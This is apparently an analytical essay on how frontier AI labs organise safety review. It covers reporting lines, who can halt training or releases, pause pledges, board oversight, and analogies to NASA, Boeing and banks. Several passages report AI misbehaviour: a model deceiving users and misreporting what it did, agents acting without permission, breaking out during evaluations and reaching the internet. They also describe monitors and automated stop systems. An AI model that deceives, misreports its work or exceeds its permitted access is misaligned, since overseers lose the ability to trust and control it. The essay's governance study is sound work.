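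If the July arrangement still held in August, a specialist's warning had to go through Jain and Glaese, and then Chen, who was responsible for building the models, before it reached the chief executive. OpenAI's written rules provide another route, through the Safety Advisory Group. How much that route helps depends on who belongs to the group, and OpenAI has not always announced changes to it. In April 2025, for example, a spokesperson said that Sandhini Agarwal had been leading the group for two months.

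OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in August after less than a year, and Achiam had reportedly left too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*. None of the titles listed on OpenAI's *Safety* news page between 7 October and 9 November announced another change in reporting lines. Ryan's *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models* reported that the company moved its robotics researchers under Chen in November. So OpenAI has not singled out safety, and its general wish to cut "side quests" before a share sale may also explain part of the July change.

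### An earlier say or a weaker one

Chen gave two reasons for putting safety under research. In the memo, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate than ever. In his statement to Wired, he said integration would give safety "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

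The argument is strong because a reviewer who first sees a model two weeks before launch can ask for a filter or a delay, but not for different training data. Dangers can also arise before release, as the Hugging Face incident showed, and a reviewer who works only on the final pre-release check will miss them. A separate department has little influence if nobody consults it, however independent it looks on an organisation chart.

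Critics reply that a team inside research has less leverage to delay or block a product, as The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* notes. Chen's first reason partly supports them. Faster releases give the head of research a stronger motive to resolve doubts in favour of launching, and that is when a reviewer most needs a superior with other priorities. His second reason concerns when reviewers join the work, but OpenAI could have brought them in earlier without changing who sets their pay and budgets.

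After placing safety under research, OpenAI paused its largest planned training run and held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so integration did not prevent costly decisions. This doesn't settle how integration affects the independence of safety review, because the decisions followed a break-in that had become public and drawn politicians' attention. A company with a separate safety department might well have made them too. The new structure can't be blamed for the break-in either, since the break-in and the reorganisation took place in the same few days.

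David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, mostly blames the company's culture rather than its reporting lines. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. Asianet Newsable quotes him describing a culture of "extreme confidence" and "perpetual sprints", in which the company releases a system and then learns from what goes wrong. He argued that this method guarantees periodic failures. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* also reports that he thinks new rules alone would not be enough, and that OpenAI responded that it keeps strengthening its practices. If Robinson is right, a new reporting line would help only as far as it slowed the sprints, for instance by giving reviewers a superior who could refuse a launch date.

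Departures like his help show what insiders saw, but they are poor evidence of where safety teams should sit in a lab, because people also resign from labs with other structures. Jacob Coxon, for example, left Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about human extinction. AI researchers also change employers often, and nobody has published comparable resignation rates for safety staff and other staff.

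### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta

Anthropic comes closest to having a risk officer. Its Responsible Scaling Officer oversees compliance with its safety framework, and in October 2024 the post went to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder who was also the chief science officer. As a founder, Kaplan is harder to push aside than an ordinary employee, and he understands the models, but he also helps to build them and owns part of the company. The equivalent in a bank would be a chief risk officer who also ran the trading floor. Some of Anthropic's testers worked further from research, including its Frontier Red Team, about 15 people who look for dangerous abilities, which belonged to the policy department in 2025.

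Google DeepMind relies more on committees. Its Responsibility and Safety Council has had two chairs: Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, a vice-president for responsibility. Neither runs model research, which gives the council some distance from the people whose work it examines. But one level up, the council's chairs and the research teams both come under Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis.

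Microsoft has had both embedded and separate staff. Its Office of Responsible AI, part of the legal and policy department, sets rules for the whole company. A second group, Ethics and Society, worked directly with product designers and had about 30 members in 2020. In March 2023, the newsletter Platformer reported that Microsoft had moved most of them into product teams in 2022 and laid off the rest in early 2023. The layoffs came while Microsoft was rushing to add OpenAI's models to its products, and it kept the Office of Responsible AI. The embedded group was easier to cut, though one case can't show that this is generally true.

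Meta split up its Responsible AI team in November 2023 and moved most of its members to the group that builds generative AI products, where they reported to managers whose job was to ship those products. The company said this would help it scale the team's work, much as Chen argued at OpenAI three years later.

The companies' own safety frameworks give little information about such arrangements. Stelling and colleagues looked for a dedicated executive risk officer in the frameworks of twelve companies, and the median score was 0%. Anthropic got 75% for describing a similar position in detail. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each got 25% for mentioning a related role without saying much about it. Risk governance as a whole also covers decision-making, audit, board oversight, culture and transparency, and the twelve companies' scores for it ranged from 7% to 49%:

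| Company | Risk governance score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% |
| OpenAI | 35% |
| Microsoft | 25% |
| xAI | 16% |
| Meta | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% |
| Median of all twelve | 20% |

One researcher scored the governance criteria and two others checked the results for consistency. A framework received 0% where it didn't mention a practice and 100% where it described exemplary practice, and it lost marks for phrases such as "may consider". A framework that matched the best score any company achieved on each governance criterion would reach 75%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores.

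The scores measure documents, and a company's conduct can differ a lot from what it has written. Google DeepMind has the lowest governance score of these six, although it has run internal safety councils for years. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, but then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually publish them. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Their organisation, SaferAI, had helped write G42's framework, which came second on governance with 38%.

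### Space shuttles, airliners and banks

Robinson wants labs to hire safety experts from industries that already manage high risks. Some of those industries have studied reporting lines after disasters, and the evidence from them is better than the evidence from AI companies.

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing about 82 seconds after launch. Engineers asked three times for images of the damage while the shuttle was in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain any. In August 2003 the Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA's organisation had contributed to the accident as much as the foam had.

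NASA already had a safety office at its headquarters, created after it lost the shuttle Challenger in 1986. But the shuttle programme funded the safety staff who worked on the shuttle, and they could not carry out detailed analyses of their own. The board thought cost and schedule pressure could therefore influence them without anyone intending it. Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam and mostly kept quiet.

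The board recommended an independent technical authority that would own the technical requirements and be the only body able to waive them. It would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs. The power to define an anomaly mattered because foam had struck shuttles on many earlier flights without causing a disaster, and managers had come to treat the strikes as a maintenance problem.

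The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets selected Boeing employees check on its behalf whether a design meets its requirements. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them and manages their careers. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the transport committee of the US House of Representatives investigated for 18 months and published its report in September 2020. The committee obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39% of the employees representing the FAA perceived potential "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

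The committee also documented cases in which the reviewers failed to represent the FAA's interests. The survey came from a whistleblower and can't show how often pressure changed a finding. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report. Still, the survey is a rare count of reviewers who felt pressure while doing the work. The report also suggests that employing reviewers outside the company doesn't guarantee their independence. FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own specialists in some disputes, including one over lightning protection on the 787.

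Both inquiries started from a disaster and traced its causes, so they don't show how many organisations with similar reporting lines had no accident. The economists Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) were able to compare organisations more broadly, using data on just over 70 large US bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk management was. The index covered whether the bank had a chief risk officer, whether the officer was one of its executives and one of its five best-paid people, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. It also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

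Banks with a higher score before the financial crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008. Their shares also lost less on their worst trading days. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year was associated with a lower risk of extreme losses in the next. Ellul and Yerramilli adjusted for other differences between the banks, but a cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid reckless loans, in which case the officer would be responsible for only part of the better results.

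Their index measures the officer's status more than her reporting line. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) studied the reporting line and found that, during the crisis, banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had higher share returns and return on equity than banks whose officer reported to the chief executive. The same doubt about cause and effect applies.

### What carries over to AI labs

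The point about money is the easiest to apply to AI labs. NASA's safety staff had an office, a title and a headquarters function, but they still depended for money on the programme they were supposed to check. Safety reviewers at a lab are in a similar position if the head of research allocates their computing time, whatever their department is called. Boeing's figures are also relevant, because lab reviewers work for the company they assess and usually answer to no one else.

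Other parts of NASA's approach transfer less well to AI labs. An independent authority at NASA could take over technical requirements that engineers had developed over decades. AI labs are still inventing their tests, and the people best able to improve them often work in the department that builds the models. If a lab moved its reviewers far from that department, they might be more independent but have to rely on out-of-date tests.

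The evidence from banks has a different weakness. Reckless loans cost a bank's shareholders money, so they benefit from a risk officer who prevents such loans. A lab's model may mainly harm outsiders, as happened with Hugging Face, which gives the lab's owners less reason to give such an officer power. Banks also lose money often enough for researchers to compare good and bad risk management. No similar record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, and a lab could have a weak safety function for years without any visible consequence.

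NASA's later practice suggests how a lab could give Chen much of what he wants while keeping what his critics want. Engineers with technical authority work alongside a project but get that authority and their funding from outside it. A lab could likewise place reviewers next to the training team from the first week, while an officer outside research sets their pay and controls a fixed reserve of computing time for their tests. The reviewers would still like their colleagues and want them to succeed. If the officer reported to the chief executive, the person responsible for the company's revenue would also still settle disputes over launches.

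## Who can stop a training run or a release

At most frontier labs, executives make the final decision on a release, and safety reviewers give them reports or recommendations. The companies' safety frameworks differ in how many executives must agree, who can overrule them, and whether a test result alone can force a stop.

### Six approval chains

The table describes the procedures in the companies' 2025 texts. Anthropic replaced its policy in February 2026, and OpenAI began rewriting its framework that summer.

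| Company | Who assesses and recommends | Who decides | Who can reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Testing staff assess; the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) recommends | The chief executive or a designee | The board |
| Anthropic | Staff write a report; colleagues and sometimes outside experts comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Nobody named, but the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust see the decision before release |
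| Google DeepMind | Staff write a safety case | A company council | Nobody named |
| Meta | Research and product teams, with reviewers from other departments | A leadership team | Nobody named |
| Microsoft | Staff write a case for release | The executives in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Nobody named, but the board has general oversight |
| xAI | Staff responsible for a particular risk | Nobody named | Nobody named |

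No ordinary reviewer has a written veto at any of the six labs. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer came closest to having one. Under the 2025 policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had crossed a capability threshold and whether Anthropic could release it. If both had to agree, the officer could block a release by withholding consent, but the policy did not specify what would happen if they disagreed.

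Google DeepMind is the only one of the six companies that leaves the decision to a council. The council resembles Weber's collegial body, except that its members are senior managers rather than the researchers who ran the tests. At Microsoft, the executives who decide must also judge whether a model's benefits outweigh its remaining risk.

OpenAI has the clearest route for reversing a decision. Its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can delay a release, according to an update that OpenAI (2025) wrote for the Paris AI summit, but the committee gets its reports from the company's leadership. The framework does not give the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) the right to appeal to the board when leadership rejects its advice. Any employee can report a suspected violation of the framework, but a chief executive who rejects the SAG's advice does not violate it, because OpenAI gives him that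 right. Leadership also decides whether to amend the framework, after the SAG reviews the proposed changes and makes a recommendation.

### Vetoes over training

These chains mainly govern releases. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed a different procedure for large reinforcement learning runs, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case for a run, and each could veto the run. The managers in charge of the run would also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. OpenAI had started to apply the proposals and expected to change them further.

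A veto would give the head of safety a real decision right, which the 2025 framework does not provide. How much it adds depends on whether she uses it independently. If three managers each recognise half of all dangerous runs and their errors are unrelated, at least one of them will veto 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of the dangerous runs. If the head of safety always sides with the research executive who sets her pay, only two independent judgements remain and the figure falls to 75%. Vetoes would also stop some safe runs. If each manager wrongly objects to one safe run in ten, together they block 27% of them.

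A veto can also affect who is chosen as the safety reviewer, because a company may hesitate to give its most stubborn critic that much power and may instead appoint someone more accommodating. An adviser who notices problems but can only argue about them could then be more useful than a veto holder who notices few.

### Thresholds that stop and thresholds that ask

Suppose a lab tests whether a model can break into ten practice networks. If the threshold is fixed at eight, the lab must stop training once the model breaks into that many, and it can't resume until new safeguards pass a test. If reaching the threshold only prompts a decision, an executive chooses what to do after the eighth break-in. She may stop the run, order more tests or decide that the practice networks were too easy.

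A fixed threshold helps a reviewer because she only has to show that the model crossed it, not persuade anyone that a delay is worth the money. But if the test for crossing it is inaccurate, the threshold can stop a harmless model or let a dangerous one through.

OpenAI's rule that development must halt at the Critical level relies on people's judgement both to start the halt and to end it. Test scores alone don't trigger a halt, because the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence. OpenAI can resume development only once it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A separate provision requires safeguards during development, but the SAG and then leadership judge whether those are sufficient.

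xAI has used actual numbers. In its August 2025 framework it made release conditional on a model lying in fewer than half the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. It reported a rate of 43% for Grok 4, which therefore passed. An outsider can check a limit like this easily, but a company can also set it so loosely that it hardly ever stops anything.

Most companies avoid committing to a measurable limit. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", with no measurable condition. The companies also tended to promise future safeguards without specifying them. They have a decent reason, since nobody knows exactly which safeguards a future model will need, but reviewers are left with no agreed standard to apply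 when the model arrives.

### Anthropic's pause pledge

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and eleven other companies followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. Other early frameworks had similar provisions. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI testing organisation METR, compared three companies and found that all three had set conditions for halting.

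The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* left the company some flexibility. If a model needed stronger safeguards that Anthropic could not implement at once, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to acceptable levels in the meantime. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve these interim measures. Anthropic could also change the requirements. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its third safety level, which no longer required protection against the most sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard.

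In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* removed the pledge. Anthropic now promised to delay development only if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also separated the measures it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and committed to publishing safety goals and regular risk reports.

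Jared Kaplan, who became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024, told Time magazine that stopping alone would not help anyone while competitors kept going. If the most careful lab stopped, less careful ones might set the pace, and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. Anthropic also argued that test results were often too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that a single company might be unable to reach the highest levels of security without government help.

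Another argument for the change is that a strict stop rule can distort the findings that trigger it. If a finding that the model has crossed the threshold would cost a company billions, everyone involved has a motive to read an ambiguous test as a pass. Reviewers might describe a danger more frankly if their finding did not automatically halt the company.

One serious objection is that a pledge to pause matters most when a lab has the most to lose by pausing, and Anthropic dropped its pledge as competition grew. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft, warned in Time that if there were no clear thresholds, danger could increase gradually without any single moment that triggered an alarm. Another objection is that the new condition for pausing applies only to a lab in the lead. If three labs are about level, each can conclude that it isn't ahead and doesn't have to pause.

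On balance, version 3.0 probably weakened the Responsible Scaling Officer's formal position. An officer who found the safeguards inadequate could cite a rule under the old pledge, but now he also has to win an argument about Anthropic's competitive position, on which a safety reviewer has no special authority. He may have gained some influence through the risk reports, because outsiders can compare what he signs with what the company does.

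Anthropic last updated its policy page on 26 May (Anthropic, 2026), so some details of version 3.0 may have changed. Even without the pledge, Anthropic decided to delay the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom, which cites TechCrunch. InfoCom reports that the company said the delay was unrelated to any safety incidents. Management made the decision, and no known rule required it.

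### When rivals relax their safeguards

Some frameworks let a company lower its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. OpenAI may do so if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer released a model with High or Critical capability and without comparable safeguards. It must also conclude that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information showing that they are. Anthropic's 2025 policy contained a similar clause, and if Anthropic had used it, the company would also have pressed the US government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others adopted them too.

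Safeguards delay releases and block some legitimate users, and they achieve little if an attacker can use another company's model instead. This reasoning can still go wrong. Suppose, for example, that one unprotected model creates a 10% yearly chance of a serious attack, and each further unprotected model adds only one percentage point because attackers already have the first.

| Labs without safeguards | Yearly chance of a serious attack |
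|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 11% |
| 5 | 14% |

The second lab can truthfully say that it adds little risk, and so can the third, fourth and fifth. Once all five have relaxed their safeguards, a lab that restores its own lowers the chance only from 14% to 13%. No lab has much reason to restore them first, although all five together could remove the risk. Stelling and colleagues warned that measuring risk against competitors could let standards weaken across all labs in this way.

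The argument also works much better for misuse than for models that act on their own. A criminal needs only one helpful model, so a second adds little. But one lab's escaped model does not reduce the damage that another lab's escaped model could do.

OpenAI's conditions make its clause hard to use openly, but a less visible provision may matter more. In its ordinary assessment of whether safeguards are sufficient, the SAG considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI does not have to announce this, so a rival's conduct can influence a recommendation without anyone invoking the clause.

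In late 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared capability limits, partly so that cautious companies would not fall behind. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before its models exceeded a limit. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs. Altman and Brockman also left open who would enforce the limits.

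### The test in India

In 2021, OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to approve releases of OpenAI's most capable models. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some users of its Bing search engine in India before the board approved it. The New York Times reported this in June 2024, based on an account by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher. Microsoft first denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that it had and said the board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

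OpenAI's directors also learned of the test by accident. According to Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about Altman, an employee mentioned it to one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting.

The joint board had formal authority to say no, but Microsoft ran the search engine and had the model, so its staff could start the test without asking. They may have done so because the test was small. Later approval is much weaker than prior approval, because a reviewer who objects then has to demand that colleagues withdraw something that already works. Kokotajlo also said the board did nothing to prevent a wider rollout after reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users.

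### Meta's automated reviews

Meta has replaced much of its reviewers' judgement with a standard procedure. This applied to updates to products such as Instagram and WhatsApp, not to frontier model releases, but it shows how a company can remove reviewers' right to stop something without overruling any of them.

At Meta, human reviewers used to assess the risks an update posed to privacy and to users, and the product team could not launch it without their approval. NPR, the American public broadcaster, reported in May 2025 that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments, so human review would no longer be the default. A product team would complete a questionnaire and usually receive an instant decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

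Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and that people would still handle new and complicated questions. But according to internal documents seen by NPR, the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025 Meta cut jobs in its risk organisation after telling staff that automated checks had replaced much of the manual work.

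Automation has advantages for independence. Managers in a hurry have less opportunity to pressure reviewers, and every team answers the same questions. Human reviewers also have more time for difficult cases when they don't have to read hundreds of trivial ones. But much of the judgement moves to the people who write the questions and decide what counts as low risk. The product team describes its own product, so it won't report a danger it fails to recognise. Zvika Krieger, a former Meta executive, told NPR that earlier self-assessments had sometimes become box-ticking exercises that missed significant risks.

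The chance that a person will stop a launch depends on how many cases the screening system passes to reviewers and how well it selects them. Suppose reviewers used to object to 50 of 1,000 updates. If they now see only 100, they may still catch most of the 50 if the system selects well, but they will catch only about five if it selects no better than chance.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI made several separate decisions to pause work in 2026. Right after the Hugging Face break-in in July, it stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters on tasks where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each workload before letting it resume. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models intended for release. Its largest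 planned run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August.

OpenAI has not named the people who made these decisions. Its August post uses "we" throughout, and a reader can't tell whether the SAG recommended a pause, anyone opposed it or the board asked for it. Under the 2025 framework, the chief executive or his designee had the authority to decide. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI described its new measures as part of a general tightening of standards as its models improve, and not only a response to the break-in.

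Pressure from staff may have contributed to the pause. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, called the pause a legitimate effort and thought more researchers would have left without it, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Several safety leaders had already left, including Sandhini Agarwal, who led the SAG in 2025. Threatening to resign can give reviewers influence that no framework grants, but each person can use that threat only once.

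In August, OpenAI announced a change that moves the decision to pause an activity down the hierarchy. If the monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Before the break-in, the default seems to have been to continue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reports that on 27 June responders had linked suspicious activity to the cyber evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed the evaluations three days later.

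The new arrangements faced a test on 20 September, when a model in training reached the internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused training for a second time. The speed of the alert does not show who had the authority to stop training on all the company's most capable models, though the company's top leadership probably made a decision of that size.

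OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can stop a model within 35 seconds. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the software running a model requests authorization from Control Room before the model produces any output. Any job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case. A monitoring model can trigger a stop, and if Control Room fails, frontier research models stop working until it recovers.

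This addresses the weakness of the India test, where people could use a model without the required approval. It does not make the approval itself more independent. Reviewers gain little if the research department can approve its own safety cases or restart a job an hour after the monitor has stopped it.

### Astra at the Critical level

When OpenAI published its 2025 framework, it had not yet worked out what to do about a model at the Critical level, but it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, pointed out this gap.

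By September 2026, OpenAI had followed its preliminary finding on Astra with a Critical designation, restarted its largest training run and begun to release the model without an updated framework. Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising safeguards, such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and additional monitoring, instead of taking them from an existing standard.

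Whether OpenAI broke its own rule is debatable. The company can argue that it "specified" adequate safeguards in August, when it described new security requirements and paused the work that did not meet them. The framework does not explicitly require the specification to appear in its own text, and "we expect to further update" is weaker than a promise. OpenAI also accepted delays and extra computing use. It estimated that its monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored, and many Astra workloads were still on hold in mid-August.

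The critics have a stronger point about independence. OpenAI wrote the standard after it had the model, when the people setting the standard could hardly ignore what each requirement would cost and how long it would delay the release. If the company had specified the safeguards in 2025, a reviewer could have compared Astra with a standard that wasn't written with Astra in mind. By August 2026, she could only help negotiate what would be sufficient. In late September, OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training requirements.

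### The shelved release

In late September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns during internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by thezvi, quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. Jain said it was more deceptive and did not always tell users truthfully what it had done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

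This is the best public example of OpenAI abandoning a release after its safety staff found a problem. The problem involved deception, which is not one of the three dangers the 2025 framework tracks, although it counts in judging whether a model with dangerous abilities is under control. So OpenAI was willing to refuse a release for reasons beyond its main thresholds.

But the case doesn't establish that Jain could have stopped the release alone. She explained the decision in public, but OpenAI has not disclosed who made it. Altman told CNBC that holding the model back was part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If the head of safety and the chief executive both wanted to hold it back, the outcome would have been the same whichever of them had the final say.

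The refusal was also relatively easy. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old, and OpenAI hoped to train new versions from the same base model. OpenAI had also just introduced two other models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and planned to release more soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Refusing a company's only new model in the month before a share sale would be much harder.

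Refusals have also come from people other than company reviewers. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done* describes how, in June 2026, the US government revoked public access to Anthropic's Fable model and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies, apparently at the government's request. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has formally requested two delays and met no resistance, according to its chair's court testimony.

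No lab has published a case in which its safety reviewers blocked a release that the chief executive wanted. Such a case would be better evidence of reviewers' power. These disputes may have happened in private, and a company has little reason to publicize that its chief executive lost. In the cases companies have made public, the stop depended on management's agreement or came from someone above or outside management.

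## Board committees and trusts

Only the board of directors has authority over a lab's chief executive. Directors appoint him, set his pay and can dismiss him. A head of safety who thinks a release is reckless can object or resign, but the board can tell the chief executive to delay it and replace him if he refuses.

### What directors need

Directors at almost every large company formally have these powers. Whether they can use them for safety depends on their legal duty, who appoints them, how much information, time and staff they have, and whether anyone believes their threats.

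Directors' legal duties determine which reasons they can give for putting safety ahead of profit. Directors of an ordinary company who forgo profit to protect the public have to explain how this serves shareholders in the long run. They usually can, because lawsuits and scandals are expensive and courts rarely second-guess an honest business judgement. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh the public's interests directly. A nonprofit's directors must put its mission first. A broader duty makes it easier to argue for caution in a board meeting, but a director who owes her seat to the chief executive, or whose own company does business with the lab, still has a reason to keep quiet.

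Directors mostly see what managers send them, and they have other jobs. If five directors on a safety committee each give it 250 hours a year, they work 1,250 hours in total, which is less than one full-time employee works. In that time they have to cover every model, incident and change to the safety framework. Without their own staff, they can ask good questions about a test report but can't rerun the tests.

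A board's power to dismiss the chief executive works best when the board never has to use it, because a chief executive who takes the threat seriously will compromise. Chief executives won't take it seriously if their removal would hurt the company more than it would hurt them.

### November 2023

In 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board had more formal power over its chief executive than most boards do. It controlled the whole company, and investors elected none of its six members. On 17 November four of them, Ilya Sutskever, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and removed Greg Brockman as chair. They announced that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them and gave no examples.

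The dismissal was legally valid, but it lasted only five days. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, learned of the decision just before the public did. The following Monday, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. Almost all of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter that threatened to follow them and said Microsoft had assured them of jobs. Many also expected to sell shares soon in a sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

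If the remaining directors had held out, they might have controlled a company with almost no staff. Late on 21 November they agreed to Altman's return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chair.

The board had the right legal duty and full appointment power, but it seems to have lacked the information, preparation and staff support to use that power effectively. Toner said in May 2024 that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. They had not prepared a lasting successor and went through two interim chief executives in three days. Because the directors wouldn't explain their reasons for removing Altman, employees who might have sympathised had nothing to weigh against their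 loyalty to him and the value of their shares.

The relevance of this case to safety review is less clear. The law firm WilmerHale investigated the dismissal for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of its findings in March 2024. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner's complaint about safety processes is somewhat at odds with that finding, although she too described a loss of trust. On either account, the directors were not trying to stop a particular model.

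Dismissal is also too drastic for most safety disputes. If directors only want three more weeks of testing, employees keep their jobs and shares, and few have a reason to revolt. A board that couldn't keep Altman out might still have been able to delay a launch. Directors therefore need powers well short of dismissal, and OpenAI's next structure gives them some.

### The California memorandum

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a new structure in which the nonprofit would no longer oversee the business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, were both investigating. OpenAI changed the plan after pressure from them, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), and kept the nonprofit in control of a new public benefit corporation. The restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, removed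 the cap on investors' returns and left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, with about 26% of the shares.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that he had secured concessions under which "safety will be prioritized". His *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed in return for his promise not to object, contains the concessions. Five of its clauses matter most for safety review.

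Clause 8 requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when they decide safety and security issues. They must ignore shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the usual rule for a public benefit corporation. Still, a director who thinks only of humanity can sincerely favour a fast release, for example because the model might speed up medical research. The clause also covers only decisions by the board and its safety committee, but managers make most of the choices that affect safety. Its effect also depends on what the company counts as a safety issue. If a new training method makes a model cheaper to run but harder to monitor, the company could treat the decision to use it as an engineering matter, and the directors could then consider profit. Not For Private Gain points out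 that OpenAI has never published its interpretation of "safety and security issues".

Clause 9 places the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) under the nonprofit and gives it oversight of how the company develops and deploys models. A contract between the nonprofit and the company must give the SSC an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. OpenAI had to send the contract to the attorney general but has not published it, so outsiders don't know whether a release needs the committee's consent or goes ahead unless the committee objects. If the committee hasn't finished its review by the planned launch date, only a consent rule would delay the launch.

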